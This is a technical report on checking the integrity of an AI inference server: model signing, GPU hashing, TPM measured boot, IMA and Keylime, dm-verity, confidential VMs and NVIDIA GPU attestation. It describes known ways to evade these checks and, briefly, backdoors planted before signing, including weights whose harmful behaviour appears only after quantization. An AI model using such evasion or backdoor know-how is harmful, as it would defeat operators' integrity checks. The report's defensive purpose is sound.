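*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports the slowest speed, at up to 26 seconds for a model of 8.6 GB, depending on the hash function. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 50 to 100 seconds for the 140 GB model. This delay matters little for a server that starts once a week, but it matters more for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises, or a company that wants to check its models every hour.

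A Merkle tree, the structure that Rekor uses for its log, can combine the shards' digests into one root. With 140 shards this saves little, because the full list of digests is only 4,480 bytes long. The tree becomes useful with small blocks. If the signer cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, the digests of the about 17 million blocks take up 547 MB. With a tree, a program can check any block against the signed root using 25 digests, or 800 bytes. After a change to one block, the signer has to recompute only that block's digest and the 25 above it.

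The root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest and changes with the block size, so the signer and the checker must use the same method and block size.

### Hashing on the GPU

An intruder can replace a file after the processor checks it and before the inference server reads it again. Two papers from 2025 propose hashing the weights on the GPU, which would narrow this gap and could also be faster.

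Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory. Thousands of small programs each hash one block of 8,192 bytes, and further rounds combine the digests in pairs until one remains. Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer, which would show whether a fine-tuning job that was supposed to change only the last few layers left the others unchanged.

On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the usual method on a CPU, with the highest figure for SHA-3. CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, and with that function the fastest version was at most 30 times as fast on the same GPU and 52 times as fast on an A100. The comparison also favours the GPU because the baseline hashed the data in sequence on a machine with 64 CPU cores. Splitting the work among those cores would have reduced the difference.

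The largest model in the tests had 1.6 billion weights. A 140 GB model doesn't fit on either GPU, and Gan and Ghodsi did not test models spread over several GPUs. Sentry's digest covers only the tensors, so the tokenizer, configuration and Python files still need an ordinary check. If the weights arrive as a pickle, any malicious code in it can run before the GPU computes a digest.

Sentry may be more useful for training data. Training jobs shuffle their data, and a normal digest changes when the order does. Sentry uses a hash whose parts can be added in any order, and keeps a running total for each data supplier. On a small image dataset, in batches of 32, authentication took 13% of the data pipeline's running time, compared with 41% when the processor did the hashing. The final total is available only after the job has read the entire dataset, so the job may train on altered data before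 it detects a mismatch.

Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, designed a similar system for Intel GPUs. If a model is too large for one GPU, the system reads it in pieces, and it can also divide a model among several GPUs. They write that the time to check 100 GB falls from minutes to seconds, but the text gives no measured time for a particular model and GPU. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is possible only for data already in GPU memory. By their own figures, the connection between processor and GPU carries 32 GB per second, so moving one gigabyte takes 31 milliseconds before hashing starts.

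Their sample code for PyTorch also reads and hashes the file, then has PyTorch load it from disk again, which leaves open the gap that the design is meant to close. The design's stronger protection depends on hardware that can include the GPU in remote attestation, which they describe as a future step.

### Backdoors under a valid signature

None of these methods can detect a problem that was in the model before its developer signed it. Google (2025) says the guarantee from model signing holds only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. An insider can compromise training. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

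The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) therefore has users decide whether they trust the signer before they check the signature. If one of the signer's claims turns out to be false, users can trust that signer less when deciding whether to use its next model. By then, however, the company may have served the bad model for months.

Liu and Tsai describe an attack in which someone prepares full-precision weights so that harmful behaviour appears only after quantization. The original weights can pass their safety tests, and repeating the quantization with an untampered quantizer will produce the same digest, so these checks can miss the attack. The company should therefore test the exact quantized file it intends to serve and record the file's digest with the test results.

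## Checking the host: boot chain, operating system and files in use

pip, cosign and the model-signing tool all depend on an honest kernel, because they read files through it. The company needs evidence about the kernel that an altered kernel cannot forge.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot stops unapproved code from starting. The server's firmware holds a list of accepted keys and digests and a list of forbidden ones. It checks the bootloader against both before running it, and the bootloader then checks the kernel's signature. Any correctly signed version passes, so a two-year-old kernel with a known flaw will still start unless somebody has added it to the forbidden list.

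Measured boot records a digest of each component before running it, but doesn't block any of them from running. A verifier later decides whether the record is acceptable. In this example, the record would show that the old kernel had started. The company can turn on both secure boot and measured boot, so that unsigned code never runs and the verifier can see which signed version ran.

The record goes into a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip or a function built into the processor. TPM 2.0 defines 24 registers for measurements, numbered 0 to 23 (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, *PRA-TLS*, 2026).

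The first block of firmware is the root of trust for these measurements. According to *Measured Boot*, part of the documentation for the open-source firmware project coreboot, this block measures itself, so an attacker who replaces it can report the original block's digest. Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot reduce this risk with manufacturer-supplied code that the processor validates at boot. On some servers, another chip acts before the firmware loads. Keylime's *Attestation Security* describes a machine whose management controller loads the firmware and the processor's microcode, so the manifest should also cover the controller's firmware.

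### The extend rule

Software cannot write a value of its choice into the TPM's boot registers. It can only extend them:

`new value = H(old value || measurement)`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and `||` joins the two values end to end. The boot registers start at zero and reset only when the machine restarts.

A toy hash function keeps the arithmetic short. It joins two two-digit numbers and takes the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the bootloader's measurement is 41 and the kernel's is 68:

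```
start                             00
extend with the bootloader (41)   0041 mod 97 = 41
extend with the kernel (68)       4168 mod 97 = 94
```

The order matters, because extending with the kernel first would give 51. If an intruder installs a different bootloader with the measurement 43, the final value is 03. The firmware records the 43 before the new bootloader runs, so the bootloader cannot erase it. With this toy function, the bootloader could still produce the expected value of 94 by recording 62 for the kernel, because 4362 leaves a remainder of 94. With SHA-256, finding such a number is infeasible.

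### Replaying the event log

The final value doesn't show which component changed. The firmware and the bootloader therefore also write an event log, with an entry for each measurement. An intruder can edit this log, so the verifier has to test it against the TPM:

1. The verifier sends a nonce and a list of the registers it wants.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and the register values with a private key that never leaves it.
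3. The server sends back the signed values and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then starts from zero, extends with each log entry in turn, and compares the result with the signed values.
5. It compares each log entry with the reference values in the manifest.

In the toy example, the intruder's server has a signed value of 03. If the intruder leaves the log alone, replaying it also gives 03, but the verifier doesn't find 43 in the manifest. If the intruder changes the 43 in the log to 41, the replay gives 94, which doesn't match the signed value.

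Checking individual entries also makes updates easier. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single opaque value for the whole system becomes unmanageable when people update its components one at a time. With the log, the company can approve two kernels and three bootloaders as five entries instead of computing six final values, one for each combination.

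A TPM can also seal a secret, such as the key for a private copy of the model, so that it releases the secret only when chosen registers hold exact values. The TPM doesn't use the log for this check, so an engineer who updates the kernel has to seal the key again for the new values. Otherwise, the server can't decrypt the model after its next restart.

### Checking files as programs open them

After boot, the kernel starts programs that the boot log doesn't cover. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) extends measured boot to these. When a program first runs or opens a file that IMA's policy selects, the kernel hashes the file, adds an entry to a list, and extends TPM register 10. With the digest of greeting.txt standing in for a real one, an entry looks like this:

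`10 <digest of this entry> ima-ng sha256:2cf24dba…9824 /usr/bin/python3`

Linux kernel documentation (2008) distinguishes rules that measure a file from rules that appraise it. IMA measures a file by recording its digest for a verifier to examine later, and appraises it by immediately comparing the digest with a required value. It can refuse access to the file if the two differ. Thomas and colleagues use appraisal for the few programs their example system depends on.

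A verifier must still check IMA's list. Keylime, an open-source verifier, has an agent on each server, a registrar that confirms each server has a genuine TPM, and a central verifier that repeats the five steps above at regular intervals. The central verifier replays both the boot log and IMA's list, and compares each listed file with an allow-list, which serves as the manifest.

Keylime's policy tool can build the allow-list from an image's file system, from the initial ramdisk (a small temporary file system used during boot), or from a repository of operating system packages. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for runtime monitoring* adds an exclude list of files and directories for Keylime to ignore, although IMA still measures them. Red Hat's procedure creates the allow-list from the monitored server's current state, which is convenient, but the list will then include any malware already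 on the server. The company should build the list from its finished image instead.

When a file is missing from the allow-list, the verifier reports a specific error, such as the one ending in `not_in_allowlist` in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of roadside traffic equipment. Keylime can then revoke the keys the server uses for its network and disks, which cuts the server off from the rest of the cluster. In a test in *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected an unlisted script in under a second. The original Keylime paper, by Richard, Rudd and others, reports response times as short as 110 milliseconds.

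### Read-only disk images with dm-verity

An allow-list can have tens of thousands of entries, and every update changes some of them. If nothing on the system disk needs to change between releases, a simpler option is dm-verity, a Linux kernel feature that checks a read-only disk image against a Merkle tree.

The engineer divides the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes, builds a hash tree over them, and puts the tree's root digest on the kernel's command line. Whenever the kernel reads a block from the disk, it checks the block against the root and returns an error if the check fails. For a 10 GB image, the tree is about 79 MB. Measured boot records the command line, so a single log entry covers every file in the image.

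The company can do the same with its model. The hash tree for 140 GB of weights is about 1.1 GB. The kernel checks the weights as the inference server reads them, so an intruder can't swap them between a check and their use. The engineer has to store the model's root digest somewhere the measurements already cover, such as the system image.

dm-verity does not recheck data that is already in memory. Logs and caches also need a separate writable disk, which it doesn't protect. An administrator can still run a program from that disk, or mount another disk over a protected directory, so the company may want IMA as well.

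### Measuring a confidential virtual machine

If the company rents its server, the cloud provider's hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can normally read and change everything in the company's virtual machine. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and signs a report containing measurements it took itself. The report can be trusted only if the processor's signing key is secret, and a physical attack might expose that key. The report does not cover the GPUs, which have to supply their own evidence.

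Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what each records on Google's machines:

| Component | Virtual TPM | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Register 0 (version only) | MRTD | Launch measurement |
| Firmware settings | Registers 1, 3 and 7 | RTMR[0] | Not recorded |
| Bootloader | Register 4 | RTMR[1] | Not recorded |
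| Kernel and its command line | Registers 8 and 9 | RTMR[2] | Not recorded |
| Applications | Register 10, through IMA | RTMR[3], if software writes to it | Not recorded |

On a TDX machine, MRTD covers the memory the virtual machine starts with. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, the processor adds this memory to MRTD block by block until the hypervisor finalizes the value, after which nothing can change it. The four RTMRs start at zero and follow the extend rule, like TPM registers.

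RTMR[3] stays empty unless software inside the virtual machine extends it. Linux 6.16 added an interface that lets programs read and extend these registers as if they were files (Linux kernel documentation, 2025). Intel has also adapted IMA to record its measurements in an RTMR on TDX machines without a virtual TPM.

SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement and no register for recording later events. On Google's machines, that measurement covers the virtual firmware and the starting state of each virtual processor. To check the kernel, the company has to use the virtual TPM, but Google points out that software, not the AMD processor, attests to those values. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) addresses this by running the virtual TPM inside the confidential virtual machine, where the hypervisor can't tamper with it. Keylime needs few changes to work with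 this design.

#### Computing the expected values before launch

A company that controls how its virtual machine starts can extend the SEV-SNP launch measurement to cover the kernel, the initial ramdisk and the command line. The hypervisor places digests of all three in the measured memory, and the firmware checks them against those digests before it starts the kernel.

The engineer can compute the result in advance with virtee's *sev-snp-measure*, an open-source tool. With the processor type in `CPU`, the command looks like this:

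```
sev-snp-measure --mode snp --vcpus 8 --vcpu-type "$CPU" \
    --ovmf OVMF.fd --kernel vmlinuz --initrd initrd.img \
    --append "roothash=2cf24dba…9824"
```

The output is a 384-bit digest that goes into the manifest. Because the command line contains the dm-verity root, this one reference value covers the firmware, the kernel and every file in the system image. Verda, a cloud provider, publishes a script that runs the tool and compares the digest with the processor's signed report.

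If the launch measurement leaves out an input, changes to that input can go undetected. Onidel's *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification* warns that if only the kernel is measured, a malicious hypervisor can put malware in the initial ramdisk or change the command line. Onidel packs the kernel, ramdisk and command line into one file so that the measurement has to include them all. Murik, in his documentation for an earlier version of AMD's technology, also warns against firmware that stores its settings between boots, because the launch measurement doesn't cover the storage area.

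For TDX, a similar tool called *tdx-measure* needs more inputs: the number of processors, the amount of memory, the firmware file, and tables that describe the virtual hardware. Changing the memory size alone changes RTMR[0], according to the documentation of *TDX Measurement Tool*. The same disk image can therefore give different values on the company's test machine and on a public cloud. A cloud customer also needs the provider's firmware file or a published reference value for it.

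Intel's verification service offers two ways to check the kernel of a TDX machine. With secure boot, the company using the service supplies a reference value for MRTD only, and the virtual firmware checks the kernel's signature. With measured boot, the company also supplies the kernel's digest, and the service compares it with the one in the event log. Secure boot requires less work at each update but accepts any kernel with a valid signature.

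### Ways to pass a check and still run other code

#### Changes in memory

IMA hashes files, so it misses an intruder who alters the running inference server in memory. Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent such changes. Thomas and colleagues point out that Linux in a TDX or SEV virtual machine is as vulnerable to malicious input and rootkits (malware that hides in the kernel) as Linux on an ordinary machine. If a rootkit controls the kernel, IMA's later entries can't be trusted. *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that the many proposed improvements to IMA also depend on an intact kernel.

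One response is to measure the running kernel again. *LKIM* (Pendergrass and McGill, 2024) describes a tool that checks whether the kernel in memory still behaves consistently with its original code. The tool can detect new kinds of malware because it doesn't work by searching for known ones. An intruder may still escape detection by restoring the kernel just before a check, and the tool doesn't examine the inference server's own memory.

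A host can also start new software after a virtual machine has sent its report. *Parma* (2023), a design for running containers in confidential virtual machines, addresses this with a measured policy that lists permitted actions. An agent inside the virtual machine checks the policy before each action.

#### Python code

Nicholas Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Illinois, tested Keylime with IMA and posted the results to the Linux developers' mailing list. IMA measured a script when he ran it directly, but when he passed the script to an interpreter as an argument, IMA measured only the interpreter.

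This is a serious gap for the example server, because most of an inference server's code is Python modules, which the interpreter reads like any other data. IMA can measure every file the administrator account reads. If the server runs under that account, those files would include the modules but also the weights, and hashing the weights would slow every startup.

Linux 6.14 added a way for an interpreter to check with the kernel whether a script may run, which lets IMA measure the script. Each interpreter has to be adapted to use this check. For now, dm-verity protects the modules better because it checks every block, whether it holds code or data.

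#### Files that IMA has already measured

IMA normally measures a file once and then again only if the file changes. Wang found two ways to exploit this. If someone moves a file to another directory on the same file system, running it there adds no new entry to IMA's list. An intruder can also put an old, vulnerable version of a program back in its original place after an update. The list already has an entry for the old version, so IMA doesn't add another, and the verifier can't detect that the old version has run again. In February 2025, IMA's maintainer replied that developers had discussed measuring files again after a set time but nobody had submitted the code.

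#### GPU kernels compiled at run time

GPU kernels compiled at run time have no reference value in advance. IMA may not record them either, because a program can send a kernel to the GPU straight from memory. Some compilers also write an ordinary library to a cache directory and load it from there. IMA measures that library, and Keylime raises an alarm because it isn't on the allow-list.

Putting the cache directory on the exclude list would remedy this but, given Wang's first finding, would also let an intruder run a program undetected. The intruder can run the program once in the excluded directory, where Keylime ignores it, then move it to a directory that Keylime checks. Running it there adds no new entry until the server restarts.

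The sample IMA policy in Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* has a similar gap. It excludes file systems held in memory from measurement, so a program that runs from one of them leaves no log entry. It is safer to put a GPU kernel cache from the test machine in the dm-verity image and block programs from running anywhere else.

### False alarms and running costs

Routine maintenance can look like an attack. TPM register 1 covers the boot order and microcode updates, so a technician who moves the network card to the top of the boot list changes the register's value. Firmware updates normally change register 0. Google starts each virtual machine with its latest firmware, and it leaves the firmware's digest out of register 0 so that harmless changes don't cause failures. As a result, register 0 alone can't reveal altered firmware with the same version number.

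Register 7, which records the secure boot settings, is also stable. Two different images signed with the same key produce the same value, so a verifier that checks only this register can't tell them apart. The company can avoid many false alarms by replaying the log and checking every entry except the boot-order entry.

Operating system updates are harder to handle. Sasaki and colleagues summarize a 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues, in which unexpected updates caused servers to fail the check. The study also found five ways to evade IMA and proposed generating the allow-list dynamically to reduce these problems. *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (Sturmann and Peters, 2025) still lists policy generation and system updates among the obstacles to wider use. The company can avoid false alarms from updates by turning off automatic updates and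 adding each update's digests to the allow-list before installing it.

Checking the host adds little overhead in most tests. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* found no noticeable slowdown when IMA measured everything during a compilation of the Linux kernel, which opens a great many files. Thomas and colleagues report an overhead of about 1.3% for their layered checks. But Red Hat warns that Keylime's file monitoring might slow a system significantly.

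Each check also takes time. In *TPM-Attest* (2026), the first check of a desktop computer with about 8,000 entries in IMA's list took 15 seconds, including 12.2 seconds to read the list and build a Merkle tree from it. Saving the tree cut later checks to about 3 seconds, of which the TPM's signature took 2.1. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports about 1.18 seconds to check a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H200 GPU.

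These figures come from test systems, not large fleets. Peters and Almasi (2021) describe continuous boot checks in IBM's cloud, where machines must pass before they run any customer's software. But no operator of a large fleet seems to have published its overhead or its rate of false alarms. Even one false alarm per server per year would mean nearly three a day in a cluster of 1,000 servers. The company can measure its own false-alarm rate by running Keylime for a month or two, including at least one round of updates, before it lets an alarm cut off a server.

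## Checking GPUs, their drivers and network devices

A server can pass every check of its boot chain and files while one of its GPUs runs altered firmware, because the host's measurements cover little of a GPU's own processors and firmware. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can measure their own firmware and send a signed report to a verifier, which compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA.

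### How a verifier checks one GPU

NVIDIA has published only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed more of it by intercepting calls between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU. Each GPU leaves the factory with a unique secret key fused into the chip. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of some of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its reports. The check then goes roughly like this:

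1. The verifier generates a nonce, which NVIDIA's driver passes to the GPU with a request for a report.
2. The verifier collects five certificates that link the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA's root certificate. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy.
3. It checks the signature on each certificate and asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of them.
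4. The GPU's signed report contains the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board). The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
5. The two versions select two RIM files, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, which the verifier downloads from NVIDIA.
6. The verifier checks each RIM's format, certificates and signature.
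7. It compares the records in the report with the values that the RIMs allow. A single mismatch fails the GPU.

The records are numbered, and each RIM marks the ones it covers as active. With invented digests, part of the last step might look like this:

| Record | GPU's report | Driver RIM | VBIOS RIM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `7a1c…` | `7a1c…` | Inactive | Match |
| 14 | `91be…` | Inactive | `44d0…` or `91be…` | Match |
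| 20 | `e5f2…` | `0b77…` | Inactive | Mismatch |
| 31 | `c608…` | Inactive | Inactive | Nothing to compare |

A GPU can therefore pass even if some records aren't compared. For instance, the first two entries are inactive in the sample file in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*. A mismatch can also have a harmless cause, such as a repair to the GPU's memory.

Because the fifth step chooses RIMs by installed version, a two-year-old VBIOS with a known flaw will match its own two-year-old RIM. The VBIOS fails the check only if NVIDIA has revoked a certificate behind that RIM, or if the company's policy lists the versions it accepts and this one is not among them.

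A pass does not put the GPU to work either. In confidential computing mode, in which the GPU encrypts its traffic with the host, NVIDIA requires the user or the control software to mark the GPU as ready with a separate command:

`sudo nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`

Sources differ on whether the GPU also enforces the check. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the check succeeds. Gu and colleagues report that the driver and the GPU agree on these keys while the GPU is starting, before any verifier has seen a report. They tested an H100, so newer GPUs may differ. The company should assume that its own startup script enforces the check, and include that script in the measured system image.

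### Reading the result

Intel's verification service can forward a GPU's report to NVIDIA and include NVIDIA's verdict in its own. Intel (2026) gives a sample result for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's Hopper. The table shows some of its fields, with their meanings from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*:

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-fetched` | `true` | The verifier could download the driver's RIM |
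| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified` | `true` | The RIM's signature is valid |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-version-match` | `true` | The RIM is for the installed driver version |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | `true` | The report contains the right nonce |
| `measres` | `success` | The measurements match the RIMs |
| `dbgstat` | `disabled` | The GPU's debugging functions are off |
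| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | `590.48.01` | The driver version, for the company's own policy |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | `true` | The request as a whole passed |

The VBIOS has the same three RIM fields. Separate fields help with repairs, because a failed download needs a different response than a mismatched measurement does.

One request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the last field summarizes the results for all of them. An engineer who checks only that field can overlook a GPU left out of the request. The company should count the GPUs in the result and compare their unique identifiers (the `ueid` field) with its hardware records.

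NVIDIA's hosted verifier returns the result as a signed token. Whoever relies on the token has to check NVIDIA's signature and the nonce, since anyone who controls the server could otherwise fake a passing result.

### How NVIDIA makes and distributes RIMs

NVIDIA generates a RIM as part of each driver or VBIOS build and publishes it through an online service. The identifiers on that service look like this:

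```
NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05
NV_GPU_VBIOS_1010_0200_882_96005E0001
NV_SWITCH_BIOS_5612_0002_890_96105E0001
NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA
```

The first is for driver version 535.104.05 on the GH100, the chip in an H100. The second has numbers that identify the board and chip, and ends with the VBIOS version, 96.00.5E.00.01, written without its dots. The other two are for a switch that links GPUs and for a ConnectX-7 network card.

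The company cannot easily check that these reference values are right. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, someone asked whether there was a way to reproduce the driver values without querying a GPU, and the reply did not offer one. The company can record its own GPUs' measurements on the day they arrive, which will let it detect later changes but not problems with the firmware already installed.

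#### SWID and CoRIM

NVIDIA uses two file formats. The older one is the software identification (SWID) tag, an XML file. The newer one is the concise reference integrity manifest (CoRIM), a compact binary format that the IETF is still drafting.

| | SWID | CoRIM |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA uses it for | Drivers and VBIOS of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards, BlueField-3 |
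| Encoding | XML | CBOR, a binary relative of JSON |
| Signature | XML signature | COSE, a signature format for CBOR |
| Digests | SHA-384 for GPUs | SHA-512 for the ConnectX-7 |

The same XML document can be written in several ways, for example with different spacing, so a SWID checker has to convert the file to a standard form before verifying the signature. A CoRIM's signature covers the bytes as they are, which leaves less room for error.

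NVIDIA lists five entries for a ConnectX-7 CoRIM: a version number for the set of measurements and one digest for each of four firmware boot levels. The BlueField-3 is a data processing unit, a network card with processors that can run their own Linux system. That system needs its own manifest entries, because a CoRIM with only firmware digests would not cover it.

NVIDIA's CoRIMs still have problems. The IETF wiki page examines a ConnectX-7 file from early 2025 and shows that its entries don't identify the product they belong to. Software therefore can't search a collection of entries by product and has to rely on the name of the whole file. Two outer markers also had to be removed before the tool used on the page could read the file, because a newer draft of the format had dropped them. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says the files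 follow draft 06 and may change once the format is final.

Each of these CoRIMs contains a link to the signer's certificate and the certificate's digest. A forger can include a link and a matching digest too, so the checker has to follow the certificates up to NVIDIA's root for CoRIMs, two levels above the signer.

### Local and hosted verification

The company can send its GPUs' reports to NVIDIA's hosted verifier or check them itself. NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, a larger verification system that runs on the customer's premises.

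| Option | Where the comparison runs | What NVIDIA's services supply | What the operator has to trust besides NVIDIA's keys and RIMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted verifier | NVIDIA's cloud | The verdict | That NVIDIA's service compares correctly and stays available |
| Local verifier | The GPU server or another machine | RIMs and revocation status | The machine that runs the verifier |
| Trust Outpost | The customer's site | RIMs and revocation data for the cache | The installation, and that its cache is recent enough |

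An intruder who controls the kernel on a GPU server could change the verdict of a verifier running there. A company can avoid this risk by collecting the evidence on the GPU server and verifying it elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks the hosted verifier highest in its title, which is fair if the alternative is a verifier on the GPU server itself. The `nvattest` tool described in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* has separate commands for collection and verification: `collect-evidence` takes a nonce and saves the GPU's signed report to a file, and `attest` checks that file against the same nonce.

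The company would generate the nonce and run `attest` on a machine that the GPU server's administrators can't change. This removes most of the hosted verifier's security advantage, but the company has to maintain its own verifier.

Even with local verification, the company still depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a verifier that uses NVIDIA's RIM and revocation services, although NVIDIA's *Integration Options* promises "zero network dependencies after setup". An isolated cluster can import RIMs in the same way as Python packages, because RIMs include their signatures. Revocation data is harder to import because the verifier normally includes a new nonce in each request to prevent replay of old answers, and a stored answer cannot contain that nonce. An isolated cluster therefore has to accept revocation data that may be days old.

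The hosted verifier also adds a point of failure. Intel warns that its service issues no combined result if NVIDIA's is unavailable, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. Using NVIDIA's service also reduces privacy, since NVIDIA says that it collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, customers will eventually have to authenticate themselves to these services, so the company should get an access key before it builds a startup procedure that depends on them.

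### What the driver measurement covers

The check against the "driver RIM" doesn't cover NVIDIA's driver on the host, despite the name. The developer who asked about the values on NVIDIA's forum had compiled and loaded a modified kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, and the GPU still passed.

According to the reply, the driver package also contains firmware for the GPU's own processors. The kernel module loads this firmware onto the GPU, which then measures it. NVIDIA's check does not examine the kernel module directly. NVIDIA's list of measurements supports this explanation, because the driver entry is "Driver UCodes", meaning microcode that runs on the GPU. The list also includes the VBIOS and the hardware configuration, but no CUDA libraries.

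| Component | Where it runs | Covered by the GPU's report | What can check it instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | GPU | Yes | |
| Firmware that the driver loads | GPU | Yes | |
| Kernel module (`nvidia.ko`) | Host or virtual machine | No | Secure boot, IMA or dm-verity |
| CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL libraries | Host or container | Not on NVIDIA's list | Lock file, image digest or dm-verity |
| Compiled GPU kernels | GPU | Not on NVIDIA's list | A checked cache in the system image |
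| Model weights | GPU | Not on NVIDIA's list | The model's signed manifest |

The kernel module is the most serious omission because it negotiates the keys that protect traffic between the host and the GPU. A malicious module could use those keys to read a customer's prompt or alter data on its way to the GPU, and the GPU's report would still be valid.

Google Cloud recommends secure boot because it lets the kernel load only GPU drivers that the Linux distributor has signed. A dm-verity image is stricter because it ties the server to one exact build of the driver. It can also hold the host's CUDA libraries.

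A hostile host may still be able to interfere with a GPU that has the right driver and firmware. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the surrounding information readable. In their analysis, an attacker who controls the host could change some of that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the surrounding information too. They tested one GPU at a time on a machine with AMD processors, and they could not analyse the path that carries most of a model's data because parts of CUDA are closed-source.

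### Tying the GPU to the host

A valid report shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware received the nonce, but not which computer uses that GPU. Suppose the company rents a server whose owner has altered the firmware on one GPU, and the company checks only the GPUs. The owner's software can forward the nonce to an untouched GPU in another building and send back that GPU's report. Every field will be accurate, but the report will describe the wrong GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes attackers using a borrowed GPU report in this way.

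Sending the same nonce to the processor and the GPU lets a verifier check that both reports are recent, but the reports could still come from two different machines.

The link has to go through software that the verifier has already checked. In a confidential virtual machine, it can work as follows:

1. The processor's report shows that the virtual machine started with the expected kernel, NVIDIA driver and checking program.
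2. That driver sets up an encrypted session with the attached GPU, and the checking program requests the GPU's report.
3. The program puts a digest of the GPU's report into a free field of the processor's report, which the processor then signs.

The verifier recomputes the digest from the GPU's report and compares it with the one in the signed field of the processor's report. An outsider can't replace the GPU's report afterwards, and the company has approved the program that chose it. This protection fails if an attacker has the processor's signing key, because the attacker can then forge a processor report containing the digest of any GPU report.

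*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) applies this to GPU servers with anonymous owners. About every 72 minutes, a validator sends each virtual machine a new nonce. The virtual machine collects the GPU evidence, adds details about the server, and binds both to an Intel TDX report through the report's user-data field. That field holds only 64 bytes, and 64 SHA-384 digests take up 3,072, so it can fit only a digest of the evidence.

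When the virtual machine boots in this design, a key service verifies only the TDX measurements before it releases the disk key. The combined check comes later, and the server receives no customer work until that check passes. A company that copies the design and keeps its model on the boot disk would therefore decrypt the weights before checking the GPUs. It is safer to encrypt the weights with a separate key and release that key only after the combined check passes.

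Intel's service links the processor and GPUs less explicitly. Its client program collects evidence from them separately, and the service returns a single signed result covering both. Whether the two sets of evidence belong together still depends on the client program, so the company should include it in the virtual machine's measured image. Intel also allows checks of the GPU alone but says they are not a complete solution.

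No finished standard exists for the combined result. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026) proposes one for Microsoft's Azure cloud. A key service would receive a statement that the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs form a single unit, instead of working this out from separate results. The proposal is an early IETF draft that expires in January 2027 unless someone renews it.

### Which GPUs and modes support the check

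NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. What the example server can do depends on which GPUs it has:

| GPUs | One GPU per virtual machine | Several GPUs in one virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Yes | All eight, in Protected PCIe mode |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | Yes | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Yes | Not listed |

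The table follows NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers. Protected PCIe mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Blackwell encrypts both. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, says Blackwell allows groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

In Protected PCIe mode, the virtual machine also controls the four switches that connect the eight GPUs. The switches have their own firmware and RIMs, so the company has twelve devices to check. The latest version of NVIDIA's result format has an optional field that identifies the switches connected to each GPU. The company can compare this field with its hardware records to help detect a GPU or switch from another server.

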